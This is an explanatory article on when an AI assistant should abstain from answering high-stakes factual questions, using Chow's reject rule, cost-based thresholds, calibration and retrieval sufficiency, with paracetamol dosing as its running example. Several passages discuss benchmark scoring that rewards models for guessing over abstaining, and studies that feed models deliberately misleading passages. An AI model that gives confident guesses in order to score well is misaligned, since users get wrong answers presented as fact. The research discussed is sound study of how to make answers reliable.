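# When an AI assistant should abstain on high-stakes factual questions

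## What it means for an assistant to abstain

An AI assistant abstains when it doesn't answer a question, for example by replying "I don't know" or by sending the user to a person or a source. Abstaining leaves the user without help, so an assistant that always abstains is useless. But a wrong answer can be much worse than no answer. In those cases, the assistant should answer only if it is likely enough to be right, and the threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Estimating how likely an answer is to be right is a separate problem, and it is harder when the assistant works from documents of uneven quality.

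Suppose a user asks a medicines assistant for the most paracetamol an adult may take in a day. The assistant searches its library and finds a paracetamol leaflet that covers side effects and storage but gives no dose. NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board, puts the maximum at 4,000 mg, or eight 500 mg tablets, and recommends less for people who weigh under 50 kg. The assistant may have learned that figure in training and could repeat it from memory. It could also give a wrong figure, such as 6,000 mg, just as confidently. Too much paracetamol can damage the liver, according to the NHS's *About paracetamol for adults*. The assistant could instead abstain and refer the user to the packet or a pharmacist.

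### Right, wrong and abstained

An assistant can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain. Accuracy, the usual measure of quality, is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly, so an abstention lowers it as much as a wrong answer does.

SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), is a test of 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on it. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Someone who chose o4-mini for its higher accuracy would get two more right answers per hundred questions, but also 49 more wrong ones.

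Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that under this kind of scoring, a guess can never score lower than an abstention. Most of the popular tests they surveyed score this way, and developers use the results to select models. They also note that the harm from an error depends on the setting. An invented meaning for an acronym, for example, does less harm than an invented load limit for a lift.

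### Where the answer comes from

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability of each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training on huge amounts of writing. This procedure doesn't look up or check facts, although later training does push the model towards true statements.

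Models almost never misspell a drug's name, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. But they can get its dose wrong, and the wrong dose reads as smoothly as the right one. Doses and birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a particular one has little basis for an answer except what such facts usually look like. In a simplified mathematical setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained only to predict the next word should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

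Retrieval is meant to help with this. Before the model answers, a search engine or database finds documents that seem relevant, and the system gives them to the model with the question. The model can then take the dose from a leaflet, which can be newer than the training text and which the user can check. But the model still generates its answer by predicting words, so the answer may leave out what is in the leaflet, misstate it, or fill gaps with material from training.

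Retrieval also fails in three ways. First, the search sometimes finds nothing relevant. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), eighteen medical experts judged the passages that a conventional system retrieved for 200 medical questions. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of a licensing exam. For 31% of the questions, none of the top sixteen passages was relevant.

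Sometimes a document is on the right subject but lacks the needed fact, as the paracetamol leaflet did. Kim and colleagues also listed 1,924 facts that an adequate answer to their questions would need, and the sixteen passages per question together contained only 40.7% of them. These figures come from one common set-up, and better search would improve them. A carefully chosen library does not guarantee good answers either. *Evaluating a Chatbot as a Companion for Patients With Breast Cancer* describes a chatbot that retrieved from authoritative German guidelines and patient information. Most ratings of its answers were good, but 20 of 104 answers were incomplete and 6 were potentially harmful.

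Sometimes the document an assistant is given is fluent, relevant and wrong. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, created such documents deliberately. For a question about who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", the genuine passage names Tami Lynn, while the altered one substitutes "Anne Archer" and still reads naturally. An outdated dosing leaflet would present the same problem without anyone intending it. The small models in the experiments abstained far less often when given misleading passages than when evidence was missing.

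Documents are sufficient when a careful reader could work out the answer from them. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this strictly. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. But the definition requires only that the documents support a plausible answer. It deliberately allows that answer to be false, because an assistant in use has no answer key to check it against. A leaflet that misprints the maximum dose as 6,000 mg is therefore sufficient. A sufficiency check can catch irrelevant and incomplete documents, but it will accept a false document that answers the question.

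### Refusing, asking back and hedging

Refusing to answer because the answer could do harm looks like abstaining, but it doesn't depend on how likely the assistant is to be right. If a user asks how much paracetamol would kill someone, an assistant may refuse even though it knows the answer well. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses "abstention" both for these refusals and for declining to answer out of uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes refusals for policy or safety reasons from abstention on questions that nobody could answer definitively. Only the narrower use, which excludes such refusals, makes sense for setting a threshold on the probability of being right.

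A clarifying question is different again, because the user has the missing fact. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. The assistant can't work that out from any document without the dog's weight. They count asking for clarification as a form of abstaining, but the user can usually reply in a moment, and the assistant can then answer. In the paracetamol case, it would be sensible to ask whether the user weighs more than 50 kg, but that would not have been enough, because the leaflet would still not give a dose.

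A hedged reply such as "probably 4 g" is still an answer, because the user can act on it. If the correct figure is 4 g, "probably 6 g" is a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues mark a wrong answer as wrong however tentative its wording, but they count advice to look the matter up online as not attempted. Kirichenko and colleagues instead count a response that communicates uncertainty or caveats as abstaining, and Wen and colleagues classify replies that decline and then guess anyway as partial abstention. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), "hedging rate" means the share of questions not attempted at all. Abstention rates from different studies are often not comparable because the definitions differ.

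Handing a question to a pharmacist counts as abstaining, and so does handing it to a stronger AI system, as in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) observes that what matters in such cases is the output of the whole arrangement. A user loses much less when referred to a pharmacist who answers within minutes than when referred to a doctor's surgery that is closed.

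### The terms on one set of 100 questions

A labelled sample is a set of questions whose answers the operator already knows. If an assistant must answer all 100 questions in a labelled sample about medicines and gets 30 wrong, its base error rate is 30%.

A confidence score is any number that ranks answers by how likely they are to be right, such as a percentage the model produces when asked, the probability it assigned to the words in its answer, or how often it gives the same answer when the question is repeated. The operator picks a cut-off, releases the answers that score above it and has the assistant abstain on the rest. If 60 of 100 answers pass, and 57 of those are right and 3 wrong, then coverage, the share of all questions answered, is 60%. Selective risk, the share of the given answers that are wrong, is 3 in 60, or 5%. Abstaining on the other 40 questions avoids 27 wrong answers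 but also withholds 13 right ones.

Selective risk is the share of answered questions that the model gets wrong, while errors as a share of all questions here come to 3%. OpenAI's error rates are shares of all questions. The rate for gpt-5-thinking-mini was 26%, but the model answered only 48% of the questions, so its selective risk was 54%. For o4-mini, the selective risk was 76%. SimpleQA is hard by design, but even the more cautious model was wrong more often than right when it answered.

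The threshold, t, is the probability of being correct above which the assistant should answer. It depends on the error penalty L, which is the loss from a wrong answer, and the abstention penalty c, which is the user's loss from getting no answer. Both are measured in units where a correct answer gains 1. Because the threshold depends on these losses, it can stay the same when the operator changes models. To apply it, the operator sets a cut-off on a particular confidence score. A threshold of 90% might require a cut-off of 97 on a model that overstates its confidence and 80 on one that understates it.

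The operator can find the right cut-off by trying several on the labelled sample. The result carries over only as far as the questions and documents in use resemble those in the sample. When they differ (a distribution shift), for example because users ask about newer drugs or the library has filled up with old leaflets, a cut-off that gave 5% errors in testing may give many more.

### Calibration and ranking

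Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are right. Of the answers scored 90%, about 90% should be correct, and likewise for every other score r:

P(answer is right | score = r) = r

This is a weaker property than it sounds. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, point out that a score which is always equal to the average meets the definition and yet cannot tell one case from another. For the 100 medicines questions, it would look like this:

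| Score | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 70% |

The score is honest, but any cut-off releases either all the answers or none of them. With a threshold of 90% the assistant would never answer anything. The reverse case is a score that puts every right answer above every wrong one and has the probabilities badly off:

| Score | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
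| 99% | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| 95% | 30 | 0 | 0% |

An operator who took these numbers at face value and released every answer above 90% would release all 30 errors. Using the same scores with a cut-off of 97%, the operator would release 70 right answers and no wrong ones.

The standard measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5, or chance level, for the constant score and 1 for the score in the lower table. The AUROC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Changing the scores while keeping their order affects neither the AUROC nor the accuracy at any given coverage, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes.

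Real models can also rank hypotheses well while giving poorly calibrated probabilities. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models experimental results from biology and asked how probable a related hypothesis was. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.737 and 0.752, but neither had a significantly better Brier score than always answering 50%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the evidence supported the hypothesis, 0 if not). The models' probabilities were systematically too low. Rescaling them against known outcomes, using a method that keeps the ranking unchanged, corrected most of the miscalibration.

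Poor ranking is the harder defect to fix, since no rescaling can improve it, and it can go unnoticed when a model answers the right share of questions. Yang and colleagues trained a small model to choose between solving a maths problem and passing it on. One version chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and was able to solve 81.8%, which makes its choices seem almost perfect. But only 79.0% of its individual choices were correct, and choosing at random at the same rate would have got about 71% right.

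### Kinds of evidence

Theorists can derive the best rule for answering from how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is, and can prove limits on the error rate. These results are exact under their assumptions, for instance that the labelled sample resembles future questions, but theorists cannot tell from the results whether a given model and library meet those assumptions.

Controlled experiments can test that by changing one thing at a time. Setiawan gave the same models the same questions with supportive, degraded, missing and misleading passages, so any change in how often a model abstained had to come from the passages. But the setup was somewhat artificial, because the misleading passages were created for the experiment and the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

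Outside researchers who observe released systems are studying the products people actually use. They can measure how often a chatbot abstains or errs on a given set of questions, but they can seldom tell why, because they cannot see which model, search engine and instructions produced a reply, and the developer may change any of these at any time.

None of this shows what users do after an assistant abstains, and finding that out requires studying them. Someone who asks about a dose and gets no answer may call a pharmacist, try another chatbot or guess how many tablets to take, and the consequences of abstaining are quite different in each case.

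## Chow's rule and the cost of error

The standard rule for setting the threshold comes from work on machines that read printed numerals. In the 1950s C. K. Chow worked at the Burroughs Corporation on systems that read magnetic-ink characters on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and the machine could either guess or reject the character and leave it for a person to inspect. Chow set out a rule for choosing between the two in papers of 1957 and 1970, both of which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

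In the 1957 paper, the designer assigns a loss to every possible misreading, rejection and correct reading. Misreadings can carry different losses. Chow remarks that registering a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than registering it as a 9. For each character, the machine computes the expected loss of every possible reading and of rejecting, and takes the option with the smallest expected loss. In the 1970 paper, Chow concentrates on the simpler case in which all errors are equally bad, and works out how many errors a system avoids by rejecting more.

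### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the assistant's best answer has probability p of being right. A right answer gains the user 1, a wrong one loses L, and abstaining loses c. On average, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L and abstaining is worth −c, so the assistant should answer when

p − (1 − p)L > −c

Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L − c. The threshold is therefore

t = (L − c) / (1 + L)

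| Error penalty L | Cost of abstaining c | Threshold t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 19 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.90 |

If an error does as much harm as a right answer does good, and abstaining does neither, the assistant should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If one error cancels the good of nine right answers, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

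Some tests of language models now use the same arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should state its penalty for wrong answers in advance. Jiang (2026) explains in *Answer or Abstain* that, at a threshold of t, a right answer then scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). This penalty is the formula above with c = 0, solved for L. A wrong answer loses 3 points at a threshold of 0.75 and 9 points at 0.90.

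On yes-or-no questions, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so under Chow's rule the assistant never abstains when t is below 0.5. Jiang proves a matching result for systems that must learn from examples both what to answer and when to abstain. For thresholds up to 0.5, the option to abstain does not improve the score these systems can guarantee in the worst case. On open questions, such as what dose to give, there can be many possible answers, and the most likely one may have a probability of only 20%, so the assistant would sometimes abstain even at a threshold of 0.3.

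### The cost of staying silent

An operator who ignores c gets an assistant that abstains too often. Suppose L = 19, c = 1, and the assistant is 93% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions. If it answers them all, it gets 93 right and 7 wrong and scores 93 − 7 × 19 = −40. If it abstains on them all, it scores −100. Answering is better, even though the score is negative, but an operator who left out c would set the threshold at 0.95 and withhold all 100 answers.

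Comparing outcomes with zero is misleading in this example because none of them has that value. Only the differences between outcomes matter. Compared with abstaining, a right answer gains 2 and a wrong one loses 18. This nine-to-one ratio of loss to gain gives the last row of the table the same threshold as L = 9 with c = 0.

The effect of c is easier to see in the chance of error that the assistant should accept:

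1 − t = (1 + c) / (1 + L)

Raising c from 0 to 1 doubles the highest chance of error the assistant may accept when it answers, whatever L is. With L = 99, that chance rises from 1% to 2%, even though the threshold falls only from 0.99 to 0.98.

The cost of abstaining can also determine which of two systems is better. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) examines models that compare two candidate answers and may abstain from choosing. With one model, turning off the random variation in its output reduced wrong verdicts by 12.8 percentage points and increased abstentions by 14.7 points. If a wrong verdict costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the central estimate is that this change lowers the average cost if an abstention costs less than 0.872. Allowing for sampling error, the reduction is clear only if an abstention costs less than 0.165. If an abstention is half as bad as an error,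 the data therefore don't establish which setting is better.

When c exceeds L, the threshold is negative and the assistant should always answer, even with a guess, because an answer that is sure to be wrong would hurt the user less than no answer. This can happen when a mistake does little harm and is easy to spot. For example, someone who asks which menu contains a setting loses a few seconds by opening the wrong one, but could wait an hour for the support desk if the assistant doesn't answer. It is hard to think of a question about maximum doses where this would be true.

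The operator can lower c by referring the user to someone who can help, and a lower c justifies a higher threshold. With L = 19, reducing c from 1 to 0 raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95. The actual value of c depends on what users do after the assistant abstains.

### How many errors an extra abstention removes

Suppose the operator raises the threshold slightly above t. The assistant now also withholds the answers that had a probability of about t of being right. Each of these had a 1 − t chance of being wrong, so each extra abstention removes 1 − t errors on average, along with t right answers. With E for wrong answers and R for abstentions, both as shares of all questions, Chow's error-reject relation is

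dE/dR = −(1 − t)

(In the 1970 paper the letter t stands for the accepted chance of error, so the right-hand side there is simply −t.)

At a threshold of 0.50, the assistant avoids one error for every two extra abstentions. At 0.90 it takes ten extra abstentions to avoid one error, and at 0.99 it takes a hundred. As the threshold rises, the assistant therefore gives up more right answers for each error it avoids. At 0.90 it gives up nine. With L = 9 and c = 0 this is an even trade, and raising the threshold further does more harm than good.

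The relation describes abstentions right at the confidence threshold. The average abstention prevents more errors, because many of the withheld answers fall far below the threshold. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested a method in which models question their own answers and abstain when their confidence is below 0.90. With one version of the method, eleven models each abstained on about 100 questions. On average, only 31.3% of those abstentions were on questions that the same model got wrong with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and the rest withheld right answers.

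That is a good result at L = 9 and c = 0, because every 100 abstentions avoid about 31 errors, worth 282 points, and give up 69 right answers, worth 69 points. The abstentions break even at an L of about 2.2. This average can still hide wasteful abstentions near the cut-off, since answers with a confidence just under 0.90 might have been right 97% of the time.

Chow used the same reasoning to show that selective risk cannot exceed 1 − t, because every answer that passes the threshold has at most a 1 − t chance of being wrong. With a threshold of 0.90, at most 10% of the answers given should be wrong, and usually fewer, because many answers will be well above the threshold.

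Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate without inspecting the output for mistakes, which is harder than counting rejections. If an assistant gives 60 answers with an average probability of 95% of being correct, about three should be wrong. This holds only if the probabilities are correct, so for an AI assistant the calculation is more useful as a test of them. If a labelled sample contains nine errors where the probabilities predict three, the probabilities are too high. Chow suggested a similar check, comparing the predicted trade-off between errors and rejections with the observed one.

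### Setting a limit when the costs are hard to compare

Some operators cannot put errors and abstentions on one scale. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) note in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the two may be measured in different physical units. A hospital, for example, might count errors in patients harmed and abstentions in hours of pharmacists' time. The hospital could instead cap selective risk, say at 5%, and have the assistant answer as many questions as the cap allows. Or, if its pharmacists can handle only 200 referrals a day, it could cap abstentions and minimize selective risk.

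Franc and colleagues prove that minimising total cost, capping selective risk and capping abstentions all lead to the same form of rule. The system ranks questions by the expected loss from answering, answers those below a cut-off and abstains on those above it. It may have to abstain at random on some questions exactly at the cut-off to use up the full risk or abstention limit. The result holds for any model, including one that does not choose the best possible answers. The system can rank questions without true probabilities, using any score that puts them in the right order.

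The rule has the same form, but the cut-off may be very different. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure of 80 answers and 80% sure of another 20, and that these probabilities are correct. If it gives all 100 answers, it should make 0.8 + 4 = 4.8 errors, which is within a 5% cap. With a threshold of 0.95 for each answer, it would withhold the 20 doubtful ones. Withholding them is clearly right at L = 19 and c = 0, because answering them is worth 16 − 4 × 19 = −60.

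Under the cap, the sure answers keep the average error rate low enough for the system to release doubtful ones too. The operator can truthfully advertise an error rate below 5%, while someone who asks one of the 20 hard questions has a one-in-five chance of getting a wrong answer. An operator who chooses a cap also implicitly chooses an error penalty, L. Releasing answers that are 80% likely to be right makes sense only if L is 4 or less, again with c = 0. Working out this implied L before adopting a cap is especially useful where the hard questions are also the dangerous ones.

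### When the probability is only an estimate

Chow's proof assumes that the system knows the true probabilities, but a language model has only estimates. The loss from relying on a bad estimate follows from the same formula. If p is the true probability, then answering is better than abstaining by

(1 + L)(p − t)

and worse by that amount when the result is negative. Suppose L = 19 and c = 0, so that t = 0.95. The assistant gives an answer it scores at 97%, but such answers are right only 90% of the time. The expected loss is 20 × 0.05 = 1, as much as a right answer would have gained. At L = 1, an answer five percentage points below the threshold loses only 0.1. The applications that most need a high threshold also need the most accurate probabilities.

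One remedy is to correct the estimates before applying the rule. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) does this for a system that turns clinical questions into database queries. Chow's rule is optimal only for "honest probabilities", so the system first calibrates its estimate. The threshold is then set by the payoffs and needs no tuning. If a model is overconfident to the same degree on all questions, moving the threshold instead works equally well.

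A single threshold is not enough when the estimates are too high for some answers and too low for others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) illustrates this with a system that sorts cases into two classes. Where the classes overlap, its estimates are too high for one class and too low for the other, so with one threshold the system accepts cases it should reject in the first class and rejects cases it should accept in the second. Moving the threshold to reduce either mistake makes the other worse. The paper therefore proposes a separate threshold for each class.

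One experiment compared five rejection thresholds with a single threshold on satellite-style images of farmland near Feltwell in England. A program had to label each pixel as sugar beet, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. The experiment used 5,124 pixels for training and 5,820 for testing. With two kinds of classifier, five thresholds gave higher accuracy on the accepted pixels than one threshold did, at rejection rates up to 20%.

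This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fumera and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same test pixels used to compare the rules. Chow's rule is the special case in which all five thresholds are equal, so the best set of five can never do worse than the best single threshold on the data used to choose them. Their experiment does not show whether the advantage would last on new images, though this does not affect the theoretical point.

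For a medicines assistant, the classes could be types of question. Suppose answers with a score of 95% are right 85% of the time for questions about doses and 98% of the time for questions about side effects. With a threshold of 0.90, the assistant should withhold those dose answers and give the side-effect answers. Because the scores are identical, it needs a separate cut-off for each type. The same reasoning could justify separate cut-offs for documents of different quality. But each cut-off needs its own labelled questions, and splitting 500 of them into 25 types leaves only 20 for each, too few to tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%.

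### Who decides how bad an error is

Estimating p is a technical problem, but someone has to choose L. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose setting L in money. The price of an error is the amount at which the organisation running the system would be indifferent between suffering the error and receiving the cash. The organisation can price abstentions the same way. They suggest an error probably costs more than $100 when a hospital uses a model to take medical notes, and perhaps $1 in an online shop's search engine.

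They also estimate the price of an error in medical diagnosis. They take $500,000 as the average payout in a malpractice suit, and assume one suit per 100,000 diagnoses and one diagnostic error per 100. Two thirds of suits stem from a genuine error. On these figures, about one error in 1,500 leads to a suit, so the price of an error is $333, though they round their headline figure up to about $1,000.

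If a right answer costs nothing, the assistant should answer when its chance of error is below the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. Suppose it costs $10 to have a clinician take over a question. Raising the cost of an error from $333 to $1,000 then lowers the accepted chance of error from 3% to 1%, which raises the confidence threshold from 0.97 to 0.99.

A more serious problem is that the figure covers what the organisation pays in court but leaves out the harm to patients in the other 1,499 cases. An operator who sets L this way will choose a threshold that suits the operator but is too low for the patients. Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation over a range of prices when the true ones are uncertain, which helps if the range includes the harm to users. The exact figure is often not critical. For example, any L from 15 to 25 gives a threshold between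 0.94 and 0.96 when c = 0.

Severity also varies within a single topic. A wrong answer about how much paracetamol to take in a day is far more dangerous than a wrong answer about whether to take it with food. Even for one question, the direction of the error matters. If the assistant states too low a maximum dose, the user may stay in pain for longer, but if it states too high a maximum, the user may take an overdose.

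Suppose L is 9 when an answer is too low and 99 when it is too high, and c = 0. If all the assistant's errors were too low, the threshold would be 0.90, and if all were too high, it would be 0.99. If the errors are evenly split, the average penalty is 54 and the threshold is 0.98. An operator can estimate the split from a labelled sample if the labellers record whether each wrong answer was too low or too high.

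*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) works out when to abstain if there are two possible answers and the two errors have unequal costs. In its diabetes example, a neural network scored patients from 0 to 1, a missed case cost twice as much as a false alarm, and withholding a diagnosis always cost 12.5. When a missed case cost 50, withholding was never worthwhile. At 200, the best rule was to call patients healthy below 0.10 and diabetic above 0.70, and to withhold the diagnosis in between. The rule required a more extreme score for a healthy diagnosis, where an error cost more. At 400, the upper limit rose to 0.90, and the system withheld a diagnosis from 70% of the diabetic patients and 57% of the healthy ones in a small test set. Total losses were still lower than without the option to withhold.

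Chow's original 1957 method and the general version given by Franc and colleagues also handle such cases. Both choose the answer with the smallest expected loss, and abstain if even that loss exceeds the loss from abstaining. An assistant that applied this rule literally to doses could state a low figure that it considers probably wrong, because a low figure is safer. A cheque reader can reasonably work like that. An assistant whose users take its answers as statements of fact would do better to raise its threshold for answering when its errors are likely to be in the more harmful direction, and to give only the answer it considers most likely when it does answer.

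L and c also depend on the user. L is low for a nurse who will check the answer against a reference book. A parent with a feverish child at two in the morning may act on the answer at once, which makes L high, and may have nobody else to ask, which makes c high too.

If each type of question has a fixed threshold, the operator can test it before release, and everyone who asks the same thing gets the same protection. Users can misjudge the danger, and the person at risk may be a child or a patient who never sees the conversation. But any list of types is crude, and the system has to sort each question into the right type.

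Letting users or operators state L makes use of things they know and the developer doesn't, such as whether anyone will check the answer or whether a pharmacy is open. Few people could name a value for L, but many could say roughly how many useful answers they would give up to avoid one wrong one. It seems safest for the operator to set a minimum threshold for each type of question and let users raise it. Users could then ask for more caution than necessary, which loses them some right answers, but not for too little, which might get them badly hurt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that models do not reliably follow a threshold stated in the prompt, so the system should apply the threshold as a cut-off on a tested score.

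## Different cut-offs for documents of different quality

When the search returns poor documents, an answer with a given score has a different chance of being right, so answers based on them need their own cut-off, just as different types of question do. The operator should not also raise the threshold, because it depends only on L and c, and a wrong dose does the same harm whichever leaflet it came from. An answer that is 93% likely to be right clears a threshold of 0.90 even if the documents were bad. The threshold should change only if the documents affect the losses, for example because the user can check the answer against a leaflet shown beside it.

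In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy can vary at a similar confidence score. They gave small models a passage that supported the right answer and asked for an answer with a percentage of confidence. They then added two passages, written by a stronger model, that supported wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B's stated confidence stayed at a similar level, but the average gap between its confidence and its actual accuracy rose from 0.09 to between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on the order of the passages. When they added irrelevant passages instead, the model became more confident.

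The contradicting passages also damaged the ranking, lowering the AUROC from 0.68 to between 0.43 and 0.60, which is close to chance and in some orders below it. A separate cut-off helps only if the score still ranks the answers within the group it applies to.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An assistant gets 900 questions about medicines, with L = 19 and c = 1, so t = 0.90. The search finds sufficient documents for 600 questions and insufficient ones for the other 300. The assistant's confidence scores fall into three bands.

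| Documents | Score | Questions | Right if answered | Value if answered | Value if withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | High | 400 | 98% | 240 | −400 |
| Sufficient | Middle | 150 | 92% | −90 | −150 |
| Sufficient | Low | 50 | 70% | −250 | −50 |
| Insufficient | High | 100 | 80% | −300 | −100 |
| Insufficient | Middle | 100 | 50% | −900 | −100 |
| Insufficient | Low | 100 | 20% | −1,500 | −100 |

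In the top row, 392 answers are right and 8 are wrong, which gives 392 − 8 × 19 = 240.

An operator who ignores the documents sees 500 high-score answers, of which 94.4% are right, and 250 middle-score answers, of which 75% are right. With a threshold of 0.90, the sensible choice is to release the high-score answers and withhold the rest. But 20 of the 28 errors released this way come from the 100 high-score answers with insufficient documents.

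If an operator considers sufficient and insufficient documents separately, they release answers with high and middle scores when the documents are sufficient and no answers when they are insufficient.

| Rule | Answers given | Errors | Selective risk | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 900 | 185 | 20.6% | −2,800 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | – | −900 |
| One pooled cut-off | 500 | 28 | 5.6% | −460 |
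| Separate cut-offs | 550 | 20 | 3.6% | −200 |

Separate cut-offs let the assistant give more answers and make fewer errors, whereas an operator normally has to trade one for the other. Both improve because the pooled cut-off releases answers that are right 80% of the time and withholds others that are right 92% of the time. No other pooled cut-off would fix this, because lowering it would release more bad answers along with the good ones.

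The separate cut-offs are a way of applying one threshold to the true probabilities, as with the two classes that Fumera and colleagues studied. They are therefore consistent with Franc and colleagues' result that a single threshold on expected loss is best.

Withholding every answer that lacks sufficient documents is the best rule in this example, but as a general policy it would withhold too many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the documents were insufficient. Sometimes the model knew the answer from training, sometimes the documents supplied one missing piece, and sometimes the model guessed right on a yes-or-no question. If the high-score answers in the fourth row were right 93% of the time, releasing them would be worth −40 and withholding them −100.

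Joren and colleagues therefore combined a yes-or-no sufficiency label with the model's confidence. They fitted a logistic regression, which predicts errors from a weighted sum of the two, and had the system abstain when the combined score was too low. In simplified form, the assistant answers when

b × confidence + d × label > k

where the label is 1 for sufficient documents and 0 for insufficient ones. If b is positive, the cut-off on confidence is k/b for insufficient documents and (k − d)/b for sufficient ones. A single cut-off on the combined score thus amounts to two cut-offs on the confidence.

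On HotpotQA, a set of questions that often need facts from several pages, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers by over 5% at about 70% coverage. It made no difference for the smaller Gemma 27B on a harder set, Musique, where the model answered only 18.4% of all questions correctly and the regression gave the label no weight. Knowing that the documents are sufficient helps little if the model often fails to extract the answer from them.

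### When the mix of documents changes

Suppose the library becomes outdated, and the search now finds sufficient documents for only 300 of the 900 questions. The assistant's accuracy within each row of the first table stays the same, and the operator doesn't change the cut-offs.

Under the pooled cut-off, the assistant now gives 400 answers, and 44 are wrong. Its selective risk has risen from 5.6% to 11%, although neither the model nor the cut-off has changed. The total value is −980, which is worse than abstaining on every question. With separate cut-offs, the assistant gives 275 answers, and 10 are wrong, so its selective risk is still 3.6%. The total value is −550, because more users go without an answer.

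The pooled cut-off fails because the accuracy of the high-score answers depends on the share of questions that come with sufficient documents. When that share drops below about 38%, their accuracy falls below 90%. An operator who drew a new labelled sample would notice the drop, but the only pooled rule left would be to abstain on every question, for a total of −900.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on real models in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They used 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, grouped by difficulty instead of document quality. They set cut-offs on an even mix of easy, medium and hard questions, aiming for an error rate of at most 10% among the answers given, and then tested on a mix in which half the questions were hard. With one cut-off, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of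 trials for Qwen3-4B and in 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. With a cut-off for each difficulty level, the error rate never exceeded 10% for either model.

Salem and colleagues first defined difficulty by the same score that the cut-off used, and that choice alone could have caused the single cut-off to fail. When they defined difficulty by another model's score instead, the single cut-off still failed in 31% and 36% of trials, and the separate ones in 2%. The separate cut-offs were stricter than necessary. Qwen's average error rate with them was 3.4%, far below the limit, so some of the improvement probably came from answering fewer questions. For a third model, Gemma-3-4B, whose scores ranked answers poorly, separate cut-offs reduced failures only from 15% to 11%.

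Separate cut-offs protect against a change in the mix of documents, but not against a change in accuracy within a quality group. Salem and colleagues also set a cut-off with one prompt, then kept it when they switched to a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step. The error rate among the answers given rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new cut-off, set on examples with the new prompt, lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

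False documents can do the same damage. In the invented example, suppose one in ten of the sufficient leaflets now gives the wrong dose and the assistant repeats it. The accuracy of the high-score answers drops from 98% to about 88%, below the threshold. The leaflets still count as sufficient and the mix looks unchanged, so only fresh labelled questions would reveal the problem.

### When the sufficiency check makes mistakes

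The operator doesn't know which documents are sufficient, so the assistant has to rely on a check, usually another model, which makes mistakes. Suppose the check labels a fifth of the insufficient cases as sufficient, so that 20 cases from each of the bottom three rows are counted in the rows above.

The high-score group then has 420 answers, of which 97% are right, so the assistant can still release them. The middle group has 170, of which only 87% are right, so the operator has to drop it. The total value falls from −200 to −300, which is still better than the −460 of the pooled cut-off. The error rate improves to 2.9%, so the damage appears only in the number of answers released, which falls from 550 to 420.

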